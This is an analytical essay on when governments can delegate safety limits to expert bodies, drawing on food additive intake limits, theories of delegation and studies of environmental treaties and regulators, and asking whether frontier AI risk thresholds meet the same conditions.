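# When expert bodies can successfully set safety limits, and whether frontier AI meets the conditions

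## What it means to let experts set a safety limit

Governments control many hazards with numerical limits, such as the radiation dose a hospital worker may receive in a year, the amount of a sweetener a person can eat every day without concern, or the quantity of ozone-depleting chemicals a country may produce. Legislators rarely work out these limits themselves. They ask a body of specialists and usually adopt its answer. This practice is called delegated expert line-setting. A government, or a group of governments, lets a body chosen for its expertise decide, formally or in practice, where a line lies. A line is a stated limit that triggers a prohibition or a required safeguard when someone crosses it.

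Some policy groups want the same arrangement for artificial intelligence. *AI risk thresholds*, a brief for the Paris AI summit of February 2025 by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, urged governments to agree on international risk thresholds for advanced AI. It cited nuclear power, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation as precedents. Whether these precedents apply to AI depends on why they succeeded. The usual explanation is that the science of the hazard was mature, the thing to be limited could be measured, few parties had to obey, and governments were willing to keep to the limit.

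### Three degrees of delegation

Expert bodies differ in how much power they hold. The weaker ones only give advice, which governments may ignore. The Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA), run by two United Nations agencies, for example, recommends intake limits to governments worldwide. When JECFA raised its limit for acesulfame K, a calorie-free sweetener, by two thirds in 1991, the European Union kept the lower limit for another 34 years.

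A government may instead have to explain itself when it does not follow expert advice. For example, when the European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts a food additive regulation that departs from the opinion of the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), it must give its reasons. The Commission still makes the final decision, but disagreeing is harder because its reasons are public and companies and member states can criticize them.

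At the strong end, the experts' decision takes effect automatically unless a legislature or a vote of member states overturns it. If a parliament is too busy or divided to act, the experts' limit still applies, whereas advice would not take effect.

An expert body can have more influence than its formal powers suggest. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, the international body for food standards, has governments as members and draws on JECFA for its science. Its standards are not binding, but World Trade Organization (WTO) agreements refer to them, so a country that wants a stricter rule may have to defend it in a trade dispute. According to *Why Would International Administrative Activity Be Any Less Legitimate?* (2008), a legal study of Codex, this leaves national regulators virtually unable to demand more protection than Codex does. That is a strong reading, since the WTO's Appellate Body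 has reversed two panels that had treated the standards as binding. Still, a minister can't ignore Codex standards as freely as ordinary advice, because doing so could lead to a trade penalty. This helps explain why governments fought over the Codex votes on hormones and ractopamine in meat.

### How toxicologists arrive at a daily intake

The acceptable daily intake (ADI) of a food additive is a convenient safety limit to analyze because every step in setting it is documented. The ADI is the amount a person can consume each day for a lifetime "without appreciable risk", in the World Health Organization's phrase.

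*Re‐evaluation of acesulfame K (E 950) as food additive* (Castle, Andreassen and colleagues, 2025), EFSA's latest opinion on the sweetener, bases its ADI on a two-year study in which rats ate feed containing up to 3% acesulfame K. The rats showed no harm at the top concentration, which came to 1,500 mg per kilogram of body weight per day. The highest dose that causes no observed harm is called the no observed adverse effect level. Dividing it by a safety factor of 100 gives an ADI of 15 mg per kilogram, or 1,050 mg a day for an adult of 70 kg, EFSA's default weight. For another sweetener, aspartame, the ADI is 40 mg per kilogram, or 2,800 mg a day for the same adult. According to IARC (2023), the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, exceeding that would take more than 9 to 14 cans of diet drink a day, at 200 to 300 mg a can.

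Regulators also had a two-year study of acesulfame K in dogs, which leads to a different limit. The EU's Scientific Committee on Food, EFSA's predecessor, relied on the dog study.

| | Dog study | Rat study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest dose without observed harm (3% of feed) | 900 mg/kg per day | 1,500 mg/kg per day |
| Divided by 100 | 9 mg/kg per day | 15 mg/kg per day |
| For a 70 kg adult | 630 mg a day | 1,050 mg a day |
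| Who relied on it | JECFA in 1983; Scientific Committee on Food in 1985 and 2000 | JECFA in 1991; EFSA in 2025 |

None of the doses harmed either species, so both figures show how much acesulfame K the experimenters chose to mix into the feed, not the dose at which it becomes dangerous. A study at 6% might have justified a higher limit.

The committees disagreed about whether to base the limit on the dog study or the rat study. The Scientific Committee on Food kept the dog study because blood levels of the sweetener rose several times higher in dogs than in rats, and because dogs took it in large single doses, which may be closer to how people consume it. JECFA preferred the rat study because none of the tested species metabolises acesulfame K, and a two-year study covers a larger part of a rat's life than of a dog's. Castle and colleagues ended the disagreement by grading both studies for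 bias. They rated the dog study at high risk and set it aside, rated the rat study at moderate risk, and Europe's ADI rose from 9 to 15.

The factor of 100 is less firmly based on evidence. *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* (2013), a review of its history, traces it to Lehman and Fitzhugh, two scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration, and calls their choice of number arbitrary. JECFA endorsed it in 1957. Toxicologists only later divided it into a factor of ten for the difference between animals and people and another ten for differences among people. In the early 1990s, the toxicologist Renwick split those tens further. The limited data would have supported larger values for some of the parts, but he chose values that still multiplied to 100 so that nobody would have to re-evaluate every chemical. No one has officially put a number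 on "appreciable risk" either. The review finds rough agreement on something between one extra case in 100,000 people and one in a million, but no way to tell whether a given ADI achieves it. Even the starting dose is less certain than it looks, since an experiment with few animals can miss a real effect, and some "no effect" doses have been associated with effects as large as 25%.

So the steps differ in kind. Feeding rats and examining their organs is science, and another laboratory could repeat it. Preferring the rat to the dog is a judgment, but experts can argue about it with evidence. The factor of 100 combines fact and judgment. Researchers can study how much species and people differ in sensitivity, but no experiment can settle how far into the most sensitive part of the population the protection should reach, because that is a decision about acceptable risk.

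### Risk assessment and risk management

Food law has separate names for the two kinds of work. In the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2002), a hazard is something in food that could harm health, while risk depends on how likely and how severe the harm is. Risk assessment is the scientific part and has four steps. For acesulfame K, EFSA's panel asked what harm the sweetener could do (hazard identification), at what dose (hazard characterisation), how much of it Europeans consume (exposure assessment), and how that intake compares with the safe dose (risk characterisation). Among toddlers, the estimate for heavy consumers reached 15.7 mg per kilogram, slightly above the new ADI. The panel thought its estimates were too high and saw no safety concern. The same estimated intake would have exceeded the old ADI of 9 by about 74%.

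Risk management follows the assessment. Risk managers weigh the policy options, based on the assessment and other legitimate factors, and choose among them. For food additives in the EU, the Commission does this rather than EFSA. The law also lets risk managers take provisional measures before the science is complete, but they must review those measures within a reasonable time.

Confusing a hazard with a risk can make compatible findings look contradictory. In July 2023, IARC classified aspartame as possibly carcinogenic to humans, based on limited evidence, and JECFA left the acceptable daily intake unchanged. IARC assesses the hazard, which is whether a substance can cause cancer at all, while JECFA assesses the risk and how much of the substance a person can safely consume.

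Risk assessment and risk management overlap in practice, even though they are formally separate. The factor of 100 includes a decision about acceptable risk, and EFSA's panel applies it by default as part of the assessment. A government that delegates the setting of a safety limit therefore also delegates some of the risk management. Food regulators have tolerated this for decades, probably because the same factor covers so many substances that no single use of it looks like a political choice.

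### The four conditions

Hazard science is the body of evidence that links an exposure, or a capability, to the harm it causes. It is mature when rival experts with the same data reach similar answers. The two committees that assessed acesulfame K, for example, disagreed for three decades, but their limits stayed within a factor of two of each other. Where evidence is thin, experts have to fill the gap with their own values or hunches, which gives a government less reason to defer to them. The requirement for mature science may be less strict than it sounds, since CFG points out that experts in radiology and food safety have set interim limits by consensus where experimental data were limited.

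An endpoint is the quantity someone measures to tell whether a company or a state has exceeded the limit. For a sweetener, it is the amount in milligrams, and the manufacturer, a government inspector and a competitor's chemist should all get about the same answer from the same bottle. This agreement prevents disputes over whether a breach happened. If only the company can run the test, or if two laboratories get different results, experts can still set a limit, but nobody can enforce it with confidence.

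The regulated community consists of the companies, laboratories or states that must obey the limit. A small community is easier to monitor and negotiate with. Its members can also monitor each other, which matters when compliance is expensive, because a firm accepts a limit more readily if it can see its few competitors accepting it too. The regulated community for food additives is large and scattered. The EU allows acesulfame K in 34 categories of food, which suggests that a limit can hold even in such a community when inspectors can buy the product in a shop and test it.

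State buy-in is the willingness of governments to adopt an expert body's limits and keep to them under pressure, such as when a limit hurts a domestic industry or annoys voters. Expert bodies need it because they seldom have powers of their own. EFSA, for example, cannot take a drink off the market, so its limits last only as long as governments support them. Keeping to a limit is harder when the hazard crosses borders, because a state that keeps to a costly limit alone loses business to other states and is still exposed to the hazards they create.

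### What it means for a line to work

A safety limit set by experts works if governments adopt it, the regulated community obeys it, and someone can revise it when the evidence changes. A limit can meet some of these conditions and fail others. Companies can ignore a limit that is in law, for example, or obey one that is years out of date. Europe's record on revising its limit for the sweetener acesulfame K is mixed. It changed the acceptable daily intake after a better appraisal of the old studies, but a generation after JECFA had changed its own.

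A limit can pass all three tests and still be set at the wrong level. For many hazards, nobody can check directly whether the limit is right, as the history of the acceptable daily intake (ADI) shows, so being able to revise it matters a good deal.

### Frontier AI and its thresholds

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The same model can write software, answer medical questions and help plan an experiment, so its developer cannot list in advance everything people will do with it.

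A threat model is an account of who or what would cause a harm with an AI system, and by which steps. For example, a criminal gang might use a model to find a flaw in a hospital's software, break in and demand a ransom. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses such accounts to calculate how much harm AI adds. For each route to harm, it multiplies the number of attempts in a year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the damage from a successful attempt. It does this for a world with the AI system and for a world without it, then takes the difference. A narrower measure is uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than without it.

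A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do, such as carry out a whole cyberattack on a reasonably well-defended target without human help. Several leading developers have written such thresholds into their own safety policies. A compute threshold is defined by the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Regulators have used training compute as a proxy for danger, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes. The EU, for example, presumes "systemic risk" above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

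Neither kind of threshold is a level of risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) contrasts capability thresholds with US aviation, where the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. It also cites the UK nuclear industry, where a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. The contrast is fair, but these thresholds are more like the sweetener's ADI, which uses a dose in place of a probability. A feeding study links that dose to what happened to the animals, but what would provide such a link for an AI model is an open question.

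All four conditions are in doubt for frontier AI. Ziosi and colleagues report that hazard science lacks a stable consensus, which they attribute to the pace of technical change. Anterola and colleagues put illustrative numbers on cyberattacks but found the evidence on biological risk too thin to support any number. Endpoints are in doubt because companies often rely on internal, proprietary tests, so outsiders struggle to verify that a model has crossed a threshold. Training compute is easier to count, but it is only a proxy for what the model can do.

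There are only a few leading developers for now, which looks promising, but their number could grow. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it run, other people can copy the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards. Even a few companies may fail to keep to a shared limit. Anterola and colleagues argue that one company's weaker threshold puts pressure on the rest to match it.

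*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that appetites for risk vary vastly between sectors, types of institution and countries. The paper gives this as a reason not to leave thresholds to industry alone, but it is equally a reason to doubt that governments would agree on a single threshold.

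## What theories of delegation predict, and how they fare in statistical studies

The four conditions are rules of thumb. Political scientists and economists have tried to explain why conditions like these should matter, and a few have tested their explanations on data about treaties and regulators. In their theories, a government or legislature, called the principal, delegates part of its decision-making power to another body, called the agent.

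### Why governments give decisions away

*Theory and Practice of Delegation to Non-Majoritarian Institutions* (Thatcher and Stone Sweet, 2002) lists four reasons for politicians to delegate. The agent may know more than they do, make the government's promises more believable, write detailed rules more efficiently, or take the blame for unpopular decisions. Most of the theory concerns expertise and believable promises, which call for different kinds of body.

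Delegating for expertise is the simpler case. A parliament that has to limit a sweetener has few toxicologists among its members, so it asks outside toxicologists for advice. It can still make the decision itself after reading the advice. Thatcher and Stone Sweet expect a principal that wants to keep its options open to also keep strong controls, such as the power to reverse the agent's decisions.

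Making a believable promise is harder. Suppose a government announces that factories must halve an emission within five years. Filters are expensive, and the owners expect the government to give way as soon as a large employer threatens to close, so they don't buy filters. After five years the industry cannot comply, which makes the government more likely to give way. The promise fails even if the government meant it. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, and the classic work on it, by Kydland and Prescott in 1977, concerned monetary policy.

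The political scientist Giandomenico Majone applied the idea to regulators. *Policy credibility and delegation to independent regulatory agencies* (Gilardi 2002) summarizes the argument. Politicians have trouble making believable promises because they look only as far as the next election and because no legislature can bind its successor. An independent agency has a longer horizon and different incentives, so companies can expect it to keep to a policy. This works only if the agency can refuse to do what the government wants. Majone concluded that an agent who merely follows orders adds nothing to the government's credibility, according to *Epistemic communities and two goals of delegation* (Dunlop 2010).

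Majone called an agent with very broad and lasting powers a trustee. The EU's Court of Justice is one when it interprets the EU treaties, since its rulings bind the member states that created it. When it interprets an ordinary EU regulation, legislators can respond by changing the regulation, so the court acts more like a normal agent. Thatcher and Stone Sweet measure an agent's freedom, or "zone of discretion", as the powers it receives minus the controls the principal keeps. A larger zone risks a larger gap between what the principal wanted and what the agent does, called agency loss, but a principal that removes the agent's freedom also loses the benefits of delegating.

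An advisory committee like JECFA can supply expertise, but advice won't help if the government's problem is that nobody expects it to keep to a costly limit. In that case, the experts' limit has to be binding, taking effect unless opponents gather enough votes to block it.

### When bureaucrats outperform politicians

Even a well-designed agency needs people who work hard at the right task. Alesina and Tabellini, in *Bureaucrats or Politicians?*, model this with an elected politician and a top-level bureaucrat, such as a central bank governor, who could each do the same job. The result is the sum of the person's ability, their effort and random noise. Observers see only the result, so they can't tell how much each contributed.

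Voters re-elect the politician if the result is at least as good as they would expect from an average replacement, so the politician maximizes the chance of meeting that standard and gains nothing from exceeding it. The bureaucrat instead wants to look as able as possible to professional peers, because a good reputation brings better jobs or pride.

Let A be the variance of ability among the people who might hold the post, and N the variance of the noise. With the value of office and the market value of talent both set to one, each person works up to the point where the marginal cost of effort equals the marginal reward:

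- bureaucrat: A / (A + N)
- politician: 1 / √(2π(A + N))

The bureaucrat's marginal reward for effort is the share of the variation in results that comes from ability. If results mostly reflect ability, a good result improves the bureaucrat's reputation a lot, which gives the bureaucrat more reason to make an effort. The politician's marginal reward depends on how likely a little extra effort is to change the election result, and more randomness, from ability or from noise, makes that less likely. The following table works through a simple case in which the cost of effort a is a²/2, so that effort equals the marginal reward.

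| Variance of ability (A) | Variance of noise (N) | Bureaucrat's effort | Politician's effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

As ability becomes more variable, the bureaucrat works harder and the politician less. This holds whatever values are chosen for office and talent, though those values determine which of the two works harder in a given row. Alesina and Tabellini conclude that technical tasks, where ability varies widely and matters more than effort, suit bureaucrats. They point out that governments tend to delegate such tasks, including monetary policy and utility regulation.

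The uncertainty in A is about how able the policymaker is. The model doesn't include uncertainty about which policy is right, so it doesn't show that this kind of uncertainty favours experts. A hazard that nobody understands is more likely to increase N, because observers then can't distinguish good judgment from luck. In the last two rows of the table, both people work less when the noise rises from 1 to 4. A poorly measured endpoint therefore makes a safety limit worse, whoever sets it.

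Alesina and Tabellini suggest that fellow professionals can judge technical work better than voters can, which strengthens the case for bureaucrats. But their result depends on those peers rewarding the bureaucrat for achieving the agency's stated goal. Alesina and Tabellini concede that an official planning a political career may worry about popularity instead. An expert who hopes for a job in the regulated industry poses a similar problem, because the prospective employer may value something other than a well-chosen limit.

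### A simple model of the gain from delegation

Alesina and Tabellini do not consider where the right limit lies. A small hypothetical model adds this question. Suppose an additive has a right limit, in milligrams per kilogram of body weight, which a legislature has to guess. Its guess is right on average, with an expected squared error of V. An expert body studies the evidence, but its estimate still has an error with variance R. The body also has a bias b, so it systematically sets the limit higher or lower than the legislature would with the experts' knowledge. The bias may come from caution, sympathy with industry or a different view of acceptable risk.

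The experts' limit misses the right one by b plus a random error that averages zero. Squaring this and taking the average gives b² + R, since the cross term vanishes. Delegation therefore gains

V − R − b².

If the state overrides the experts with probability p and goes back to its own guess, the gain becomes

(1 − p)(V − R − b²).

| | V | R | b | Gain if the state never overrides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
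| Experts can find out most of the answer | 16 | 4 | 3 | 16 − 4 − 9 = 3 |
| Experts can find out little | 25 | 20 | 3 | 25 − 20 − 9 = −4 |

In the top row, the legislature is typically wrong by 4 mg, which is 16 units of squared error. The experts are typically wrong by 2 mg and have a bias of 3 mg, which together make 13 units, so delegation is better. In the bottom row, the legislature is less certain, with a typical error of 5 mg, but delegation is worse because the experts' own error is almost 4.5 mg. Their knowledge removes only 5 of the 25 units of squared error, while their bias adds 9. The legislature's uncertainty therefore favours delegation only if the experts can reduce it. The largest bias the legislature should accept is the square root of V − R, which is about 3.5 mg in the top row and 2.2 mg in the bottom row.

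Overriding the experts one time in three cuts the gain in the top row from 3 to 2. It also cuts the loss in the bottom row from 4 to about 2.7, so the power to override limits the damage from a bad body. The formula treats overrides as random, but real ones are not. A government does better than the formula implies if it steps in when the experts are most biased, but if it steps in when a domestic industry complains, it removes the limit in the cases the limit was meant for. The formula also omits Majone's problem, which is that companies may expect an override and neglect a limit that the government would in fact have kept.

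In this model, a bad measuring instrument makes the outcome worse whether or not the legislature delegates. If inspectors enforce the limit with an additional random error of variance 10, the expected squared error in the top row rises from 16 to 26 for the legislature and from 13 to 23 for the experts, so delegation still reduces the error by 3. If the experts also have to rely on the bad instrument for their research, R rises too. At R = 10, delegation increases the error by 3.

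### Choosing experts who agree with the legislature

Because the bias is squared, a legislature has good reason to look for experts who share its view of acceptable risk. Under what theorists call the ally principle, a principal choosing among equally informed agents picks the one whose preferences are closest to its own. *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure* (Jo 2010) shows that the principle can fail when the agent is an organization whose head and staff disagree. In the model, the staff make a first decision, and the head can change it but loses some utility by doing so.

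Suppose the legislature wants a limit of 0 on some scale, the staff want 6, and the head will accept any proposal within 2 points of the head's own preference rather than go to the trouble of changing it. If the head prefers 1, which is close to the legislature's position, the staff can propose 3 and get it. If the head prefers −2, which is further from the legislature's position and on the opposite side from the staff, the most they can get is 0, which is what the legislature wanted. A chair's opinions are therefore a poor guide to what an expert committee with a strong secretariat will decide.

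Researchers have also tested the ally principle on US data, and Jo reviews the results. No one has a good measure of an agency's preferences, so most studies compare united government, when one party controls both the legislature and the executive, with divided government, when the parties share control. The assumption is that a united government can more easily appoint allies. Epstein and O'Halloran found that Congress delegated less under divided government in important laws after the Second World War. Volden found no such link in state welfare programmes from 1935 to 1996. Jo considers the results of a study of state Medicaid laws from the mid-1990s unclear. Divided government is a distant proxy for bias, so these studies are weak evidence either way.

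Bendor and Meirowitz (2004), in *Spatial Models of Delegation*, show that surprisingly many of the standard results depend on the assumption that uncertainty is the same whichever policy the agent picks, which the illustration above also assumes. This is doubtful for safety limits, because regulators usually know more about the effects of exposures close to those people already experience than about exposures far outside that range. Huber and McCarty (2004), in *Bureaucratic Capacity, Delegation, and Political Reform*, find that the usual principles do not hold when the bureaucracy has little capacity, partly because weak agencies have less incentive to comply with legislation. A new expert body may have little capacity for some years.

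### What experts share, and what science can't answer

Whether experts can reduce the uncertainty depends partly on whether they agree on how to do so. The political scientist Peter Haas used the term "epistemic community" for a group that agrees in this way. In Dunlop's account of his definition, the members have recognized expertise in a policy-relevant subject and share values, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. JECFA and the EU's Scientific Committee on Food came close to fitting this definition, but in their long dispute over the dog and rat studies they disagreed over standards of evidence.

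In the illustration, shared beliefs about causes and shared standards of evidence keep R small. But an epistemic community also shares values and a policy aim, which produce b. The people who understand a hazard best often study it because they want something done about it, so a government can't expect to get their knowledge without their preferences.

Dunlop examined how independence affects such groups by comparing two sets of scientists who advised the European Commission on growth hormones in meat. The Commission picked and closely supervised one committee, while the other group was more self-governing. As the theory predicts, close control produced advice that served the Commission's aims. The theory also predicts that the more independent group would make the policy more credible, but Dunlop found no support for this. Credibility came from choosing experts whose views fitted those of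 the wider society. A single dispute can't establish a general rule, but this one is a counterexample to the idea that independence is enough to make policy credible.

David Cash and colleagues, who studied how research influences environmental policy, argue that expert advice is effective when people see it as salient, credible and legitimate. Advice is salient if it answers a question the decision-maker faces, credible if the evidence and reasoning are technically sound, and legitimate if the process was fair to people with different interests and values. (Majone uses "credibility" to describe promises rather than evidence.) These qualities can conflict. For example, a panel that excludes everyone with industry ties may look more legitimate to the public but lose some of the people who know the product best.

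Even a united and respected community of experts cannot answer some questions. The physicist Alvin Weinberg used the term "trans-science" for questions that can be asked of science but that science cannot answer, and a leading example was the effect of very low doses of radiation. Often the difficulty is just the size of the experiment. Suppose a chemical causes a disease in one of every 100,000 animals, and the disease never occurs otherwise. Researchers would need about 300,000 animals for a 95% chance of seeing even one case. If the disease also occurs naturally, as cancer does, they would need many more.

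Laboratories get around this by giving a few animals large doses and extrapolating to lower doses, but the extrapolation relies on assumptions that the experiment can't test. Experts may agree on those assumptions by convention, as they did with the factor of 100. A government can then adopt a stable limit, but the agreement doesn't reduce R and makes the remaining error harder to see.

### Can experts settle a conflict of values?

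The model assumes that there is a right limit to find. Two scholars challenge the thinking behind this assumption. Sheila Jasanoff, who has studied science advisers at US regulatory agencies, argues that advisers and officials negotiate where science ends and policy begins, so the boundary is partly political. Daniel Sarewitz, a scholar of science policy, argues that research often fails to calm a controversy about values and can inflame it, because a complicated subject gives each side findings that support what it already wanted.

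Suppose consumers would choose a pesticide limit of 10 and farmers would choose 16, and both know all the facts. Experts with perfect knowledge, so that R is zero, might set the limit at 13. For each group, that limit has a bias of 3 and a squared error of 9. More research can't reduce that error, because everyone already knows the facts.

The usual reply is that politicians can settle the value question and give the experts a narrow mandate. Alesina and Tabellini note that monetary policy in the United Kingdom works this way. Politicians decide how much inflation to accept, which is a value judgment, and set a target. The Bank of England then makes the largely technical choice of the interest rate needed to reach it.

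Alesina and Tabellini's analysis also suggests a limit to this reply. In their example, a policymaker produces a "cake" and divides it among three voters. A politician needs only two votes, so he gives two voters half each and the third nothing. A bureaucrat instructed to be fair gives each a third. Voters who don't yet know whether they would be left out prefer the fair bureaucrat. But if nobody can specify fairness in advance, the bureaucrat's division may be arbitrary, and voters who dislike risk may prefer the politician, who gives something to two of the three. Politicians always want to keep such decisions, because handing out benefits helps them win.

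Experts have sometimes divided money fairly. In India, a non-political Finance Commission distributes some federal revenue among the states by criteria such as poverty, and a Planning Commission that included politicians also made transfers. Alesina and Tabellini cite research by Stuti Khemani, who found that the Finance Commission's transfers followed the stated goals of equity more closely than the Planning Commission's did. The Finance Commission's criteria existed before it divided the money, as a narrow mandate requires.

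Safety limits vary in how well they meet this requirement. US aviation has a numerical target for acceptable risk that engineers can work towards. The acceptable daily intake has no such target, so its 100-fold safety factor came to include the value judgment that a narrow mandate is meant to leave to politicians. The reply to Jasanoff and Sarewitz is therefore sound in principle, but it requires politicians to state the acceptable risk precisely, which they often prefer not to do.

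### What makes environmental treaties work

Statistical tests of these ideas are rare, and most examine arrangements that only resemble experts setting limits. The largest body of evidence concerns international environmental regimes, which are sets of rules that states agree on, usually by treaty, to deal with a particular problem. *The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* (Breitmeier, Underdal and Young, 2011) compares two projects that turned case studies of these regimes into numerical data, one led by Edward Miles and colleagues and the other the International Regimes Database.

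To get more cases, both projects split each regime into components or into periods before and after a major change. Coders then scored each case on factors such as how well the parties understood the problem and how much their interests conflicted. The researchers call a problem "malign" when the parties' interests conflict badly. They call the states that want strong action "pushers" and those that resist it "laggards".

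| | Miles and colleagues | International Regimes Database |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regimes | 14, two of them not environmental | 23 |
| Cases | 44, of which 37 were usable | 92, giving 172 codings |
| Who coded | The project's own team, from its case studies | Experts, usually two per case |
| Measures of success | Change in behaviour; solving the problem | Compliance; improvement in the problem |
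| Correlation with poor understanding | −0.36; −0.31 | −0.30; −0.20 |
| Correlation with a malign problem | −0.11; −0.12 | −0.27; −0.31 |
| Correlation with powerful pushers | 0.40; 0.21 | −0.17; −0.15 |

The correlations, which are averages after controlling for one other factor at a time, are modest, but poor understanding goes with less success on all four measures. In Miles and colleagues' best-known result, the chance of a significant or major improvement in behaviour is 95% when a capable regime deals with a well-understood problem that isn't malign, and about 11% when a weak regime deals with a malign and poorly understood one. This large difference can't be credited to knowledge alone, because capacity and conflict also differ between the two cases.

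Breitmeier and colleagues therefore also used qualitative comparative analysis to search for combinations of conditions that lead to success. This method rates each case high or low on every condition and identifies the combinations that successful cases share. In Miles and colleagues' data, all but one of the successful combinations included a good understanding of the problem. In the database, all of them did. Good understanding was never sufficient by itself, and many regimes failed on problems that people understood well. Some combinations are based on only two or three cases, and the results change with the cut-off between high and low.

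This supports the condition that hazard science should be mature. It also fits the illustration, in which a large R can cancel the benefit of delegation. In both data sets, problems that were both malign, meaning that they involved conflicting interests, and poorly understood were especially unlikely to be solved. In Miles and colleagues' data, conflict did less harm when knowledge was solid. A plausible explanation is that a state that dislikes a limit can use scientific doubt as an excuse to resist it, and loses this excuse when the science is clear.

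The evidence on state buy-in is less consistent. Regimes with powerful pushers were more successful in one data set and slightly less successful in the other. This is partly because power matters more when states' interests conflict. In the database, the correlation between powerful pushers and compliance was 0.53 where interests were most incompatible and −0.14 where they largely agreed. But the pattern reversed when Breitmeier and colleagues instead measured conflict by states' incentive to defect. The two projects' coders also disagreed about who was powerful. Where they scored the same regimes differently, the database's coders rated the pushers as stronger in about 70% of cases.

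In the database, regimes with detailed and demanding rules had better compliance and did more to improve the problem they addressed. Regimes with legally binding rules had hardly better compliance than those without, and did less to improve the problem. This may be because states are reluctant to make demanding rules binding, which would leave the binding rules weaker on average. A government that wants an effective limit should therefore not assume that a treaty is better than a detailed standard that states follow voluntarily.

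These numbers have serious limits. The 172 codings in the database come from only 23 regimes, and most cases appear twice because two experts scored them, so they contain much less information than 172 independent cases would. Coders may also judge a problem as well understood because they know that states solved it. Regimes that improved knowledge changed behaviour more, with a correlation of 0.59 in Miles and colleagues' data, but causation could run backwards, because states that already cooperate may find it easier to fund joint research.

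Selection is a further problem because the data sets contain only regimes that states managed to create. They therefore can't show what stops governments from agreeing in the first place, and they show little about how success ends. When Breitmeier and colleagues used their main model to predict changes within a regime over time, it predicted improvement fairly well but missed every decline, so it doesn't help predict whether a limit will last when it becomes burdensome. The models they compare also have no variable for how well people can measure the endpoint or how many parties must obey, so two of the four conditions remain untested.

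### Which regulators get independence

National regulators more closely resemble expert bodies, but studies of them address a different question. Gilardi tested whether governments grant regulators independence where, according to Majone's theory, governments need credibility. The sample covered 33 regulators of electricity, telecommunications, financial markets, food safety and pharmaceuticals in seven Western European countries. Gilardi scored each on 21 features of its legal position, such as how long its head serves, who can dismiss the head, who controls the budget and who can overturn decisions. An average score of 0 means a government ministry does the job itself, and the maximum is 1.

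Regulators of economic matters were clearly more independent than those for food and medicines. Britain's telecommunications regulator scored 0.74 and its Food Standards Agency 0.41, although its medicines agency scored 0.70. Regulators were less independent in countries with many veto players, meaning parties or institutions that must agree to a change of policy. This fits the theory, because a government that can't easily change its policies needs an independent agency less to make them believable. Economic regulation, veto players and the interaction between them accounted for about 47% of the variation in independence.

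The support for Majone is only partial, however. Majone expected the credibility problem to arise in social regulation, which includes food safety, as well as in economic regulation. Gilardi's initial, narrower hypothesis was that independence goes to regulators of newly opened markets, but this explained only about 21% of the variation. The broader split between economic and social regulation fits better, but it came afterwards, so it is less convincing than a prediction made in advance.

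The result is somewhat discouraging for safety limits. Governments seem to give less independence to bodies that protect health than to bodies that reassure investors. They may want only expertise from the health bodies, and advice is enough for that. Or ministers may expect voters to blame them for a food scandal no matter who set the limit. Gilardi's data can't show which explanation is right.

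Governments also copy each other. *The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010) reviews evidence that a government is more likely to create an independent regulator when more of them already exist in other countries and sectors. According to the paper, independent regulators became the default, and governments eventually needed a reason not to have one. Their popularity is therefore weak evidence that they work.

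Independence in law may also differ from independence in practice. Gilardi and Maggetti compare the two for 16 regulators. Maggetti had assessed practical independence through features such as how often people move between the agency and politics or industry, how often the agency is in contact with them, and how much outsiders influence its decisions. Germany's financial regulator was more independent in practice than on paper, while Sweden's was less independent in practice. Across the sample, legal independence explained only 5% of the variation in practical independence from politicians.

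With only 16 cases, the study doesn't prove that the law is irrelevant. The estimated slope is 0.37 with a standard error of 0.43, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.55 to 1.29. The data are compatible with legal independence carrying over fully into practice, having no effect, or even reducing independence in practice. The study does show that individual regulators can depart a long way from their statutes, so a government can't judge an expert body by reading its founding law. None of this research measures whether the independent regulators made better decisions.

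### How often regulators follow their advisers

Even if a regulator usually agrees with its expert advisers, that does not show that they influence it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is a natural case to study, because it asks committees of outside specialists to vote on some drug applications and is free to decide otherwise. Suppose a committee and the agency's own staff read the same trial results, ignore each other, and each reach the correct verdict 90% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both are right in 81% of cases and both wrong in 1%, so they agree 82% of the time without any influence.

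The choice of cases also distorts the rate. The FDA doesn't send every application to a committee. If it sends mainly the difficult ones, the agency and the committee will disagree more often than they would over an average drug. If it sends cases where it has nearly decided and wants support, they will agree more often. A better test would look at applications on which the staff had recorded a view before the committee voted, and count how often the agency then decided differently. Even that would measure only whether the advice had an effect, since an agency can follow its experts and still make a bad decision.

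## Cases in which expert limits held

Case histories can show, at least roughly, whether the favourable conditions or the expert body came first, which statistics on treaties and regulators can't. In the four cases below, governments adopted limits that experts had worked out, most of those who had to obey did so, and experts later revised the limits. These cases can show which of the four conditions a new body can start without, but not how often delegation works, because all four are successes.

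### Radiation doses

A congress of radiologists founded the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) in 1928. The ICRP is a registered charity with no legal power, but virtually all national radiation rules are based on its advice, according to *The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (2007).

Radiologists had suffered burns and some had died of cancer, but the founders, like everyone else, did not know how the risk of cancer depended on the dose. They did have a unit of measurement, adopted by the same congress. Their first limit, in 1934, was meant to prevent visible injury and allowed roughly 500 millisieverts (mSv) a year in modern units. The millisievert is a unit of dose adjusted for the type of radiation and the organs it reaches. The average American receives about 6.2 mSv a year from natural and human-made sources, according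 to *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* (Pappas, 2026).

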